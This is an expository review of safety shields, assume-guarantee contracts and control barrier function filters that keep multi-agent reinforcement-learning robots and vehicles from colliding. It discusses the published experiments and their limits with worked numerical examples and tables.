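One drawback of merging is that if all the agents gather in one place, their shields become a single central one. To keep the computation manageable, these shields check only a fixed number of steps ahead, and Brorholt and colleagues object that this doesn't guarantee safety forever. For example, a shield that checked only one step ahead would let the robots that obey one step late go from four cells apart to two while still driving towards each other, and it could then no longer prevent the crash.

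Factored shields also don't save much computation if many robots crowd into the same region. Brorholt and colleagues argue that these shields scale well only when very few agents ever interact.

### Collisions and rewards in the experiments

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested both kinds of shield on the four two-agent maps from their experiment with collision penalties. They trained the agents with CQ-learning, and each factored shield covered a block of 3 × 3 cells. The table gives averages over ten training runs. No agents collided on any map with either kind of shield.

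| Map | Collisions without a shield | Reward without a shield | Reward with a central shield | Reward with factored shields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISR | 0.4 | 89.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Pentagon | 0.2 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 84.9 |
| MIT | 0.9 | 30.4 | 73.9 | 38.0 |
| SUNY | 0.3 | 84.8 | 88.4 | 83.8 |

They then trained four agents at a time on two navigation tasks, "cross" and "antipodal", using only factored shields. The learning algorithm, MADDPG, uses neural networks and trains the agents centrally for decentralised execution. Over 20,000 training episodes, agents without shields had about 207 collisions in the cross task and about 14,419 in the antipodal task, while agents with shields had none in either.

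The proof already implies zero collisions when the model is right, so these results mainly confirm that the software works in a simulator with simple, known rules. They also show that shields were practical to compute for small problems, since every shield in the study took less than two minutes on an ordinary computer.

The paper concludes that shields guarantee safety "without compromising the learning performance". The evidence for this is fairly good for the central shield, which raised the reward on three maps and lowered it slightly on Pentagon, where the agents also took about one step longer. In principle, a central shield allows every collision-free way of doing the task, so the agents can still find the best safe policy. Blocking crashes during training may also make learning steadier.

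Factored shields did worse than the central shield on all four maps, and worse than no shield on two. The gap was largest on the MIT map, where the reward was about half that with the central shield. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that delays from switching shields can make the policies less efficient. But the agents took only 1.6 more steps on this map, and each step loses 1 point, so delays account for less than 2 of the 36 points lost. Hitting a wall carries a 10-point penalty and could explain more of the loss. CQ-learning may also be poorly suited to this map, since independent Q-learning earned 77.3 there without a shield.

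In the antipodal task, the agents without shields earned more reward than the shielded ones. They averaged about 0.7 collisions per episode and lost only 1 point for each, so driving through each other barely lowered their reward. The reward is therefore a poor guide to which policy anyone would want on real robots, but it does show that avoiding collisions reduced performance on the task as it was scored. The claim that shields don't harm performance holds for the cross task and most of the results with central shields, but it is too strong for the study as a whole.

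### What the guarantee assumes

The proof covers only the model, so a collision that the model leaves out can still happen. Suppose the corridor's model updates the distance using only the two moves. With orange in cell 6 and blue in cell 5, it predicts that (right, right) will keep the robots one cell apart. But the wall stops orange, and blue drives into orange. To prevent this, the model has to record when a robot is at the end of the corridor.

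In Alshiekh and colleagues' version of the game, any behaviour that contradicts the model counts as a win for the shield. This makes the game solvable, since nobody could build a shield against every imaginable event, but it also means that the shield no longer guarantees the robots' safety if the model is wrong. Könighofer and colleagues add that a shield can't ensure that a camera has classified an object correctly.

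Xiao and colleagues tested shields whose model was a neural network trained on the agents' own experience. With four and eight agents, the safety rate fell below 100% but stayed above 90%. The learned model may not be the only cause of the drop, because the researchers also removed the agents' brake in this experiment.

When some risk is unavoidable, a shield can use probabilities instead of the worst case. It then allows an action if the agent could still keep the total risk within a limit by acting as safely as possible afterwards. Könighofer and colleagues show that the total risk can still far exceed this limit. In their example, the limit is 10% over four steps, and at each step the agent can choose a safe action or one with a 10% chance of disaster. The shield allows the risky action because the agent could choose the safe one from then on. But it applies the same reasoning at every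 step, so an agent that takes the risk all four times has a 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34% chance of disaster.

The 2021 method also assumes that every agent observes the full joint state. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) calls this a strong assumption that most real tasks don't satisfy. If orange is behind a shelf and could be one cell away or three, the shield can't determine whether to let blue move right.

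Finally, the robots have to obey the shield. If a person drives the orange robot and ignores the shield, orange becomes part of the environment, and the shield has to allow for anything it might do. In the corridor, the winning region is then empty, because orange can always chase blue into cell 1. More open spaces can leave room to escape. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a demonstration in which a drone delivered parcels on a grid, shielded against a second drone that was assumed to be trying to hit it. The shielded drone never crashed, and it learned the task in a fraction of the time an unshielded one needed.

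A central shield also requires communication, because it must collect every robot's intended move and return its corrections before any robot moves. When two robots are two cells apart, the shield can let either one step towards the other, as long as they don't both do so. Robots that choose without knowing each other's moves lose this flexibility. Adalat and colleagues use an abstract version of this situation to show that if each robot may take only moves that are safe whatever the other does, neither can step towards the other.

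## Can each agent follow its own rule and the team still be safe?

In the example from Adalat and colleagues, two agents each pick 0 or 1, and only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe. The team earns the most reward from (1, 0).

| | Agent 2 picks 0 | Agent 2 picks 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 picks 0 | Safe | Safe |
| Agent 1 picks 1 | Safe, highest reward | Unsafe |

Suppose each agent has its own local shield and the agents can't communicate. The strictest local shield permits an action only if it is safe whatever the other agent does. Picking 1 isn't always safe for either agent, so both must always pick 0, and the team never gets its best outcome. If agent 2 promises always to pick 0, agent 1 can safely pick either number, and (1, 0) becomes possible again. A promise is a formula, such as G (agent 2 picks 0), that the agent's own shield enforces.

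This promise rules out (0, 1), although that pair is also safe. Local shields can't block every unsafe pair without also blocking at least one safe pair. A local shield gives its agent a list of permitted actions, and because the agents choose independently, the team can end up with any combination from their lists. Those combinations always form a rectangle in the table. The three safe pairs form an L, and the largest rectangle that fits inside it has two cells. A central shield can permit all three pairs because it checks both choices before either takes effect.

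### Splitting a central shield

*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) shows how to divide a central shield into local ones that need no communication. For each situation, the algorithm starts with one joint action that the central shield allows. It then considers each agent's other actions one at a time, adding an action to that agent's list of allowed actions only if every resulting combination with the other agents' lists is safe.

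If the algorithm starts from (0, 0) and processes agent 1 first, it adds 1 to that agent's list, because (1, 0) is safe. It can't then add 1 to agent 2's list, because that would allow (1, 1). Agent 1 has what Melcer and colleagues call the "right of way". The order is arbitrary and doesn't depend on reward. If the algorithm had processed agent 2 first, agent 2 would have got the right of way and the team would have lost its best outcome.

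In the six-cell corridor, when the robots are two cells apart, the central shield allows eight of the nine joint actions. If blue has the right of way, it may make any move, while orange may only stay or back away, which leaves six joint actions. If each robot could make only moves that are safe whatever the other does, only four would remain.

A local shield must also keep track of the situation without seeing what the other agents did. The algorithm leaves out any action that would make two different shield states look the same to an agent.

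The resulting team never takes a joint action that the central shield would have forbidden, and every agent always has at least one permitted action. The agents don't need to communicate, but the method is still hard to scale because the central shield must be computed first. For two agents on a grid, computing it took about five minutes on a laptop, and splitting it took less than 30 seconds.

The researchers tested the local shields on the four grid maps that ElSayed-Aly and colleagues had used. The central shield allowed an average of 23.30 of the 25 joint actions, and the local shields allowed 22.07. These averages include situations in which the agents are too far apart to collide, so the difference must be larger when the agents are close.

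No shielded agents collided. Agents with local shields earned less reward than agents with a central shield in six of the eight comparisons, which covered each map with fixed and random starting positions. Melcer and colleagues describe the differences as generally within the margin of error. That description fits most of them, but with random starts, agents with local shields earned 8.1 points less on Pentagon and 5.0 less on SUNY, both more than twice the standard error.

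In another test, two agents had momentum and could see their relative position but not their relative velocity. From a fixed start, unshielded agents collided or drifted too far apart 34.3 times per 100 episodes. Shielded agents never did, because their shields calculated the velocity from successive positions. Agents with local shields earned more reward than those with a central shield, 82.8 against 70.9. Having fewer options may have made it easier for two separate learners to coordinate.

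All of this depends on the model behind the central shield. Melcer and colleagues wrote several models with "subtle but serious bugs" before they had an accurate one. They later tried to learn a shield without a given model or safety specification in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

### When agents see different things

The 2022 method assumes that all agents observe the same information. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, drop this assumption. Each of their local shields keeps a list of all the situations that fit what its agent has seen so far, and permits an action only if it is safe in every one of them. When the agent has little information, the list is long and there may be no such action, in which case the shield fails because it has no action to permit.

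The table shows results for a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles, where agents picked at random from their permitted actions. The viewing distance is in cells, and an agent with a distance of 0 can't see its neighbours.

| Agents | Viewing distance | All reached their targets | Shield failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 92.9% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 90.6% | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 29.5% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 2 | 53.3% | 2.2% |
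| 3 | 1 | 25.6% | 41.4% |

With shields, no two agents ever entered the same cell, whereas without them this happened in 72.7% of runs with two agents and 96.9% with three. But the experiment counted only shared cells as collisions, so agents could still swap places. A failed shield is also a serious problem in practice, because a real robot has to do something even when no action is known to be safe.

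A more cautious shield never failed in these tests, but it mostly kept the agents from moving. With two agents, both reached their targets in only about 5% of runs.

### Shields that merge and split

Robots need to give up less freedom of action if they can communicate when they are close, as in the merging shields of Xiao and colleagues. While two agents share a merged shield, either can take the right of way as needed, and the shield splits when they move apart. Each shield covers every position its agents could reach in the next k steps, and an agent that is about to leave that area gets a new shield.

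Dynamic shields worked for larger teams than methods that compute everything in advance could handle. In a simulation with continuous movement and momentum, 12 agents had to spread out over a set of landmarks. Agents trained with a penalty for collisions averaged 38.2 collisions in testing, while agents with dynamic shields had none and earned slightly more reward.

The drawback is that agents have to share information and compute new shields while moving. Looking only k steps ahead can also reveal a danger too late to prevent a crash. In a predictable environment, one could rule this out by requiring each k-step plan to end with all robots stopped, provided they can safely stay stopped.

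### Promises in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues avoid both the central shield and the communication with assume-guarantee reasoning, a method for proving a large system correct one component at a time. The notation ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩ means that component C guarantees G as long as assumption A holds.

Their main example is a line of cars, numbered from back to front. The environment drives the car at the front, and a learning agent drives each of the others. Each agent sees its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Every second, it sets its acceleration to −2, 0 or 2 m/s². For each following car i, the gap dᵢ to the car ahead must stay between 0 and 200 metres.

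When each car is responsible for the gap ahead of it, no local shield can guarantee car 2's gap unless car 2 may assume that car 1 won't hit it from behind. In this model a crash brings both cars to a permanent standstill, so car 2 could do nothing about its gap after being hit.

Writing φᵢ for "dᵢ stays between 0 and 200 metres", the proof becomes a chain:

- ⟨no assumption⟩ car 1 ⟨φ₁⟩
- ⟨φ₁⟩ car 2 ⟨φ₂⟩
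- ⟨φ₁ and φ₂⟩ car 3 ⟨φ₃⟩

and so on up the line. Each car relies only on promises already proved for the cars behind it, and together the promises make the whole line safe. The cars don't communicate while driving.

In the three-car case where the central shield took 78 minutes to compute, the local shields took 3 seconds. With the full 200 metres, a local shield took 6.5 seconds, and every following car in a line of ten could use a copy of it.

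The promises also make learning easier. Since no car gets hit from behind, a car's experience depends only on what happens in front of it. The agents can therefore learn one after another, starting at the front. Each trains behind cars whose policies no longer change, which removes the moving target problem.

In the ten-car line, performance was measured by the sum of all the gaps over 100 seconds, with a lower total being better. Agents trained in order reached a total of 26,435, or an average gap of about 29 metres. Shielded cars that chose at random averaged about 80 metres, and a single policy that controlled all nine following cars did only slightly better. One unshielded policy reduced the average to 19 metres or less, but at the risk of a crash.

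To use the method, someone has to find suitable promises, which Brorholt and colleagues call "an art", and an order in which to prove them. The order is obvious for a line of cars, but two robots that meet in a corridor may each need to rely on the other, and then there is no obvious order.

### Promises that depend on each other

When agents rely on each other's promises, their proofs may not guarantee safety. Suppose that each agent in the 2×2 example promises that (1, 1) will never occur. Agent 1 may assume agent 2's promise, so it concludes that picking 1 is safe. Agent 2 reasons the same way. Each proof is valid on its own, but both agents pick 1 and (1, 1) occurs.

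Adalat and colleagues avoid this by checking all the promises together. They call the full set, with one promise for each agent, a contract. To certify a contract, their algorithm

1. checks that the promises together imply the team's safety formula;
2. combines the model of the environment with an automaton for each promise, which records whether the promise has been broken;
3. deletes every combined state in which a promise is already broken, or in which the agents have no lists of actions whose combinations all lead to states that remain;
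4. repeats the deletions until nothing changes, and accepts the contract if the starting state is still there.

In the flawed example, the algorithm would not let both agents have 0 and 1 on their lists, because the combinations would include (1, 1). It would have to remove 1 from one of the lists.

The agents still rely on each other in a certified contract, but the proof is no longer circular because it uses induction over time. All promises hold at the start. If they have held up to the present step, every combination of permitted actions leads to a state where they still hold and the agents again have safe lists. The promises and the safety formula therefore always hold.

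A contract in which both agents promise only to avoid (1, 1) is safe once certified, but it doesn't determine who gets the right of way. A fixed tie-breaking rule decides that, and it may choose the wrong agent. If one agent instead promises to always pick 0, the other gets the right of way. This contract is safe whichever agent makes the promise, so the team can try both versions and keep the one that earns more.

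A bandit algorithm makes this choice during training. Such algorithms divide their attention between the option that looks best and options they know less about. The agents train for five or ten episodes under one contract, and the algorithm records their average return. It then picks the contract with the highest value of

μ + β √( ln(1 + N) / n ),

where μ is the contract's average return, n is how often the algorithm has tried it, N is the total number of trials (or 1 if that is larger), and β sets how much to explore. Older trials count for less, because the agents' policies keep changing. Suppose β = 1, contract A has μ = 8 and n = 4, and contract B has μ = 7.5 and n = 0.5. Contract A scores 8.65 and contract B scores 9.35, so the algorithm tries B again although its average is lower.

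This kind of exploration can't cause a violation, because every contract in the library is already certified and the agents switch contracts only between episodes. They have to communicate then to agree on the next one. If the library includes a contract that permits the best safe policy, the team can in principle learn that policy, but there is no proof that the bandit algorithm and the learning agents will find it.

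### How well the contracts worked

Adalat and colleagues tested 15 combinations of learning algorithms and safety methods in six simulated environments. Pressure Plate had three agents and the other environments had two. They trained each combination three times, for a million steps each time. The table's last column gives the number of certified contracts whose promises are stricter than the safety rule.

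| Environment | What the safety rule forbids | Contracts checked | Certified | Stricter than the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car Platoon | Gaps that are too small or too large | 12,001 | 22 | 1 |
| Connector | Blocking a reserved route | 4,097 | 81 | 1 |
| Flatland | Deadlocked trains | 4,097 | 337 | 2 |
| Level-Based Foraging | Failed attempts to pick up food | 4,097 | 390 | 1 |
| Pressure Plate | Cutting off an agent's way back | 2 | 1 | 1 |
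| RWARE (a warehouse) | Staying in the way of a robot with a requested shelf | 1,369 | 16 | 0 |

In Pressure Plate, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, goes through to the goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Under the strictest local shield, it can never enter a doorway, because the others might step off their plates. The certified contract requires the other two to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, so it can go through.

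Connector, Pressure Plate and RWARE have no local shields that satisfy the safety rule against every action by the other agents. In the other three environments, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with the strictest shields, and came close to the returns of a centrally controlled team with a central shield. The study plots the returns as learning curves but gives no table of final values. The proof rules out safety violations under any certified contract.

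Training with contracts took between 0.73 and 1.04 hours for one of the two algorithms that used them, slightly less than with the strictest shields in all four environments where both were available. One of the four, Pressure Plate, used a simpler rule that kept the runner out of the doorways. These times exclude the search for certified contracts, which is probably the part that grows fastest with team size.

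The results are good evidence that promises help compared with the strictest local shields. They are weaker evidence that a team needs contracts, because none of the 15 combinations used right-of-way shields like those of Melcer and colleagues. Such shields exist wherever a central shield does, provided all agents observe the same information. They would also have allowed some of the coordinated behaviour. The bandit algorithm had few contracts to choose from, since no environment had more than two with stricter promises. Only the Car Platoon rule directly forbids collisions.

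### Broken promises and human drivers

Promises make the team more efficient, but they also make each agent depend on the others. If agent 2 promises to pick 0 and a fault makes it pick 1, agent 1 may pick 1 at the same time, and neither shield can prevent the crash. With the strictest local shields, agent 1 would have picked 0 and the fault would not have caused a crash.

A fixed order limits how many proofs a broken promise can invalidate. In the line of cars, the proof for car 1 doesn't depend on any other car's promise, and the proof for car 4 depends only on the promises of cars 1 to 3. In a contract certified as a whole, one broken promise can invalidate the proof for every agent.

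Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that once an assumption fails, the original specification no longer defines what the shield should do. When their system, built for a single agent, detects such a failure, it pauses the agent, weakens the assumption to fit what happened, and computes a new shield. If no shield can meet the original requirements under the weaker assumption, the system weakens the requirements too.

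Their example is a mine pump that must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane. The first shield assumes that the two never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both requirements, so one has to be relaxed. Robots that can stop safely can reasonably pause while a new shield is computed. Cars on a motorway can't, and the new shield comes too late if a collision is the first sign that an assumption has failed.

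Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues (2020) prove in *Rules of the Road* that traffic is safe if every car follows their protocol. Each car must always be able to brake to a stop safely, cars ahead take precedence over those behind, and cars that want conflicting lane changes exchange messages to decide which goes first. They also prove that every car makes progress, but only for sparse traffic. The safety proof doesn't cover traffic with human drivers, because it requires everyone to follow the protocol and human drivers can't exchange the messages.

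*Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) assumes less about other drivers. It assumes that they often but not always obey traffic laws, and that they don't make a collision inevitable. In return, the automated car obeys the law unless doing so would lead to an inevitable collision. These assumptions are more realistic, but a proof that covers every run can't rely on something that is only often true, and the second assumption excludes the most dangerous drivers.

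A human can instead be treated as part of the environment, as the front car is in Brorholt and colleagues' example. That car is not bound by any guarantee, and the shield of the car behind it allows for any of its three possible accelerations. The following cars are therefore safe however erratically it drives, as long as it never brakes harder than 2 m/s². Real cars can brake several times harder. A shield that allowed for harder braking would need longer gaps and, like RSS, would still need a limit on how hard the car in front can brake.

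## How is separation kept in continuous motion?

The shields described so far choose from a short list of actions, such as five moves on a grid or three accelerations for a car. A drone or a wheeled robot can set its speed to any value within a range, and does so many times a second, so a shield would have no list to choose from. Engineers instead use a safety filter, which takes the command proposed by a policy, trained or not, and replaces it with the nearest safe one. The filter usually tests safety with a control barrier function, a formula that measures how much room the robots have left.

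### Limiting how fast the gap closes

Suppose two round robots of radius r are at positions p₁ and p₂. A simple barrier function for them is

h = ‖p₁ − p₂‖ − 2r − m,

which is the gap between the robots minus a margin m for errors. The robots are safe while h is zero or more. Checking h alone would reveal a problem only once the margin was gone, so the filter limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt + αh ≥ 0.

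The engineer picks the positive number α. If α is 1 per second, the robots may approach each other at up to 1 m/s when h is 1 metre, at up to 0.1 m/s when h is 10 centimetres, and not at all when h is zero.

The proof is short. Multiplying the condition by exp(αt), which is always positive, turns its left side into the derivative of exp(αt)·h. That product therefore never decreases, so

h(t) ≥ h(0)·exp(−αt),

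and if h starts at zero or more, it never becomes negative.

In this example, the robots are 0.6 metres wide, the margin is 0.1 metres and α = 1. Their centres are 1.5 metres apart, so h is 0.8 metres. The policy sends blue to the right at 1 m/s and orange to the left at 0.6 m/s. They would approach at 1.6 m/s, twice the limit of 0.8. The filter has to take a total of 0.8 m/s out of the two speeds, and it chooses the split that minimises the sum of the squared changes. Taking 0.4 m/s from each robot gives a sum of 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, while taking all 0.8 m/s from one robot would give 0.64. Blue therefore drives at 0.6 m/s and orange at 0.2 m/s. If either robot had also been moving sideways, the filter would have left that part of its velocity unchanged, because sideways motion doesn't change the distance at that instant.

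A larger α lets the robots come closer before the filter acts. With α = 1, the filter starts to slow these two when h is 1.6 metres, and with α = 5, when h is 0.32 metres. But the proof assumes the filter works continuously, and a real computer updates its commands at intervals. With α = 5 and an update every 0.3 seconds, the robots could move closer by 1.5 times the remaining room before the next correction. Robots that hold their velocities constant between updates avoid this if α times the interval is at most 1.

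### One program for the whole team

For a team, the filter corrects all the velocities together. If ûᵢ is the velocity proposed for robot i and uᵢ is the corrected one, the filter finds the values that

minimise Σᵢ ‖uᵢ − ûᵢ‖²

subject to nᵢⱼ · (uᵢ − uⱼ) + αhᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every pair of robots i and j,

with every uᵢ within the robot's limits. Here nᵢⱼ is the arrow of length 1 that points from j to i, so nᵢⱼ · (uᵢ − uⱼ) is the rate at which the two robots move apart. A problem with squares to minimise and linear constraints is a quadratic program, and computers can solve one of moderate size in real time.

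For twenty robots, the program has 40 unknowns, two for each robot's velocity, and 190 collision constraints, one for each pair. For a thousand robots, it would have 499,500 constraints. Even so, the filter doesn't have to search through joint states as a central shield does, because someone has already worked out by hand a formula for which situations are safe.

*The Robotarium* (2016) describes a laboratory where outside users run their own programs on a swarm of small robots, with a filter of this kind between the programs and the motors. In one demonstration, ten robots swapped places. The paper states that the filter modifies commands only when collisions are imminent, but it can also slow robots that would pass each other safely. Suppose two robots drive towards each other at 1 m/s each, in parallel lanes 1 metre apart. When they are still 2 metres apart along the lanes, the distance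 between them is 2.24 metres and is shrinking at 1.79 m/s. With the numbers above, the filter allows only 1.54 m/s, so it slows them down.

### Each robot takes half

The program for the whole team needs a central computer that knows every robot's position and proposed velocity. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, showed how the robots can do without one. They divide each pair's constraint between the two robots. For the simple barrier function, an equal division gives

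n₁₂ · u₁ ≥ −½αh for robot 1, and −n₁₂ · u₂ ≥ −½αh for robot 2.

Adding the two inequalities gives the original one. Each robot now solves its own small quadratic program, with two unknowns and one constraint per neighbour. It needs its neighbours' positions, but not the commands they are about to choose. The program leaves out robots that are too far away to collide with it soon.

In the example, each robot may approach the other at 0.4 m/s. Blue slows from 1 m/s to 0.4 and orange from 0.6 to 0.4. The squared changes add up to 0.40 instead of 0.32, so the split makes the robots adjust slightly more than necessary. The excess is larger when one robot doesn't need its half. If orange is parked, blue still has to slow to 0.4 m/s, although 0.8 would be safe. Local shields have the same drawback.

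The split also fails if only one robot takes part. A wall or a cart pushed by a person does not satisfy half of the constraint, so the robot has to satisfy all of it. The robot also has to know which of its neighbours share the constraint and which do not.

Reciprocal velocity obstacles divide the work of avoiding a collision in a similar way. A robot's velocity obstacle is the set of velocities that would lead to a collision if its neighbour kept its velocity. If both robots steer fully out of each other's way, each then finds its old course clear, turns back, and has to swerve again. Van den Berg, Lin and Manocha stopped this oscillation in 2008 by having each robot make half of the velocity change. Their method checks whether straight paths would lead to a collision, so it would let the two robots in parallel lanes pass at full speed. Wang and colleagues point out a weakness of velocity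 obstacles in general, which is that they assume robots can change their velocity instantly and then hold it.

### Free of collisions and already doomed

Real robots need time to brake. Suppose blue and orange drive towards each other at 1 m/s each, in a corridor too narrow for them to pass, and each can brake at 1 m/s². Their closing speed is 2 m/s and can fall by 2 m/s every second, so they need 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 metre to stop. If their centres are 1.5 metres apart, they have not collided yet, and the simple barrier function is well above zero, at 0.8 metres. But even if both brake as hard as they can, they will still collide, at a closing speed of about 0.6 m/s.

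A barrier function for such robots has to include their speed. Wang and colleagues use

h = √(2(a₁ + a₂)(D − D_min)) − v,

where D is the distance between the centres, D_min is the smallest distance allowed, a₁ and a₂ are the robots' braking limits, and v is the closing speed. The square root is the highest closing speed from which the robots can still stop in time. With D_min = 0.7 metres, it is 1.79 m/s at a distance of 1.5 metres, so h is −0.21 and the state counts as unsafe. At 2 metres, h is +0.28. The filter now corrects accelerations instead of velocities, and the robots can still divide each constraint between them.

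The RSS following distance rests on similar reasoning, but it guards against the front car braking, and the rear car has to respond. Here both robots brake to avoid each other, and the formula includes no response time. Like RSS, it counts only braking, so in open space it rules out some states from which the robots could still swerve to safety. The limits a₁ and a₂ can differ. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, had already developed filters for teams whose members move differently, motivated partly by mixed traffic of cars and trucks.

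The required correction can exceed what the motors can deliver, especially when a robot has several neighbours at once. The 2017 method makes the robot brake as hard as it can if the method's program has no solution, and Wang and colleagues prove that this prevents a collision. They tested the method on wheeled robots with controllers designed to make them collide, and all the robots reached their goals safely.

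*GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) later reported simulations of the same fallback. Nearly all the robots stayed clear of one another, but many never reached their goals because they kept braking. The researchers suspect that the few collisions came from the simulation's time steps, which the proof does not account for.

### Learning the barrier function

The formula above works because the robots are simple. A small quadcopter has a state of 12 numbers and has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways. No general method exists for writing a barrier function for a team of quadcopters that accounts for the limits of their motors, so several groups have trained neural networks to act as barrier functions.

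Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, train two networks together. One outputs h for an agent and the neighbours it can see, and the other outputs the agent's command. The training penalises the networks when

- h is too low in a state where agents start;
- h is too high in a dangerous state;
- dh/dt + αh is too low in a state where h is positive.

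A smaller penalty keeps the commands close to those of a simple controller that heads for the goal. The networks accept any number of neighbours in any order, so agents trained in a group of 8 can fly in a group of 1,024. While flying, an agent can also check whether its command violates the barrier condition and adjust the command if it does. With 1,024 drones, the agents needed this adjustment in about 15 to 17% of cases.

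GCBF+, published in a journal in 2025, adds a theorem that covers teams of any size. The method treats the team as a graph, with a link from each agent to everything within its sensing range. A neighbour at the edge of this range has no influence on h, so h doesn't jump when a neighbour comes into view. Only a limited number of robots fit inside the range without colliding, so h never depends on more robots than that. If h satisfies the barrier condition in every such neighbourhood, and the agents act accordingly, a team of any size that starts in the safe set stays safe. Earlier proofs each covered only one team size, including the proof for a 2023 version of the method in Zhang, Garg and Fan's *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control*.

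The training also accounts for states that are not yet collisions but will lead to one. For most of the simulated robots, a state counts as safe only if the current policy avoids collisions for the next 32 time steps. Reducing this to four steps lowered the safety rate. The command network learns to imitate the solutions of the central quadratic program, so the deployed agents don't have to solve it.

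The two papers' safety rates look comparable but measure different things.

| Method | Agents in training | Agents in test | Safety rate | What the rate measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qin and colleagues, commands adjusted in flight | 8 | 1,024 | 99.5–99.6% | Share of time that agents spend at a safe distance |
| Qin and colleagues, no adjustment | 8 | 1,024 | 97.3–97.4% | The same |
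| GCBF+ | 8 | More than 1,000 | Over 80% | Share of agents that never collide |

If every agent collided for 10 steps of a 4,096-step run, the time-based rate would be 99.8% and the other rate would be zero. Even a time-based rate of 99.6% means that about four of the 1,024 drones are too close to something at a typical moment. The GCBF+ figure comes from much harder tests, in which the number of agents rose from 8 to 1,024 in the same space. With more space, GCBF+ brought over 98% of 1,024 agents safely to their goals among 128 obstacles.

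Hand-written filters did worse in the crowded tests. With α = 0.1, they were about as safe as GCBF+, but far fewer agents reached their destinations. With α = 1, the corrections exceeded the agents' limits and collisions increased. In hardware tests, six small drones under GCBF+ swapped places 32 times without a collision, although a true collision rate of 9% per trial would still produce that result one time in 20.

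### What a learned certificate is missing

An engineer can use algebra to check a hand-written barrier function at every state, but training checks a learned one only at the states it visits. Qin and colleagues give this as the main reason their agents are not 100% safe. The GCBF+ theorem doesn't guarantee that the trained network is safe, because it assumes that the barrier function h satisfies the barrier condition, and nobody has shown that the network does. Zhang and colleagues describe a formal proof for their networks as "difficult, if not impossible".

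Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) attempt such a proof in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*. After each round of training, a verification program searches for a state in which the network breaks the barrier condition. If it finds one, that state goes into the training data and the cycle starts again. The certificate is complete when the search proves that no such state exists. It also includes a second function that guarantees progress towards the goal. Verifying a large team directly would take too long, so the method verifies a small system and reuses the result in larger ones built from the same parts. Zhou and colleagues tested it in simulation on groups of robots and lines of vehicles. The proof allows for some error in the model of how the vehicles move, and holds only if the real error is no larger.

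In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write the safety rule by hand and let the agents learn everything else. For each constraint, they add a variable equal to the room left before it is violated. The positions, speeds and remaining room must together lie on a surface, the constraint manifold, and the controller permits only motion along it. The closer the remaining room gets to zero, the more slowly it can shrink, so it never runs out. The controller computes the corrected command with a direct formula instead of a quadratic program, which cut the estimated training time from 137 hours to 9.4.

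Their theorem states that the whole team stays safe if every agent starts on its surface and follows the controller. Among other things, it assumes that

- the constraints are symmetric, so both agents in a pair enforce the same one;
- each agent observes its neighbours' positions and velocities;
- a robot on a flat floor is never at the limit of more than two constraints at once, which excludes some encounters with three neighbours.

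The symmetry matters because the safety distance is sufficient only if both agents brake. At a closing speed of 2 m/s, two robots that each brake at 1 m/s² need 1 metre. If one ignores the rule and keeps driving, the other needs 2 metres and has to reverse. The list of observations also seems to omit the neighbour's acceleration. Because the safety distance depends on the closing speed, its rate of change depends on the neighbour's acceleration as well as its velocity.

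In simulation, fewer than 2% of agents violated a constraint. Guo and colleagues attribute these violations to time steps, estimation errors, moments with too many active constraints, and each agent considering only its three nearest neighbours. Agents trained in groups of three stayed almost perfectly safe in groups of up to 21.

*Graph-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Topology* (Xiao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that works directly from laser distance readings and was run on wheeled robots. The filter predicts where a command will take the robot, draws a safety disc around that point, and accepts the command only if the readings show that the whole disc is free. Otherwise it tries other turns at the same speed or at 80% of it. Because the readings capture only one moment, another robot can still drive into the free space.

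### Stuck face to face

In the first example, blue and orange were driving straight at each other. If each applies its own half of the constraint, the filter keeps reducing their speeds but never turns them. With α = 1, h falls as 0.8·exp(−t), so after five seconds h is about 5 millimetres and the robots are almost stationary. They remain safe but will never reach their destinations. The central program does no better, because it subtracts the same amount from both speeds, and blue, which has the higher proposed speed, ends up driving orange backwards at 0.2 m/s.

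A filter makes the smallest change that keeps a robot safe at that instant, so it rarely sends the robot on a detour. On an open floor, two robots whose paths are slightly offset can slide around each other, because the filter doesn't change their sideways motion. Larger groups, or robots beside a wall, can block one another permanently.

Wang and colleagues have each robot add a small disturbance to its commands when it detects a deadlock. All the robots follow the same rule, as drivers do in traffic. Two robots facing each other will pass if both steer to their own right, but if each picked a side at random, they would still block each other half the time.

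Another remedy is a planner that gives the robots intermediate goals. Guo and colleagues tested their controller with and without a learned planner. In the table, an agent is successful if it stayed safe and reached its goal.

| Task | Safe, no planner | Successful, no planner | Safe, with planner | Successful, with planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robots share out a set of goals | 97.6% | 49.2% | 99.8% | 87.3% |
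| Each robot has its own goal | 98.8% | 71.0% | 99.7% | 71.9% |
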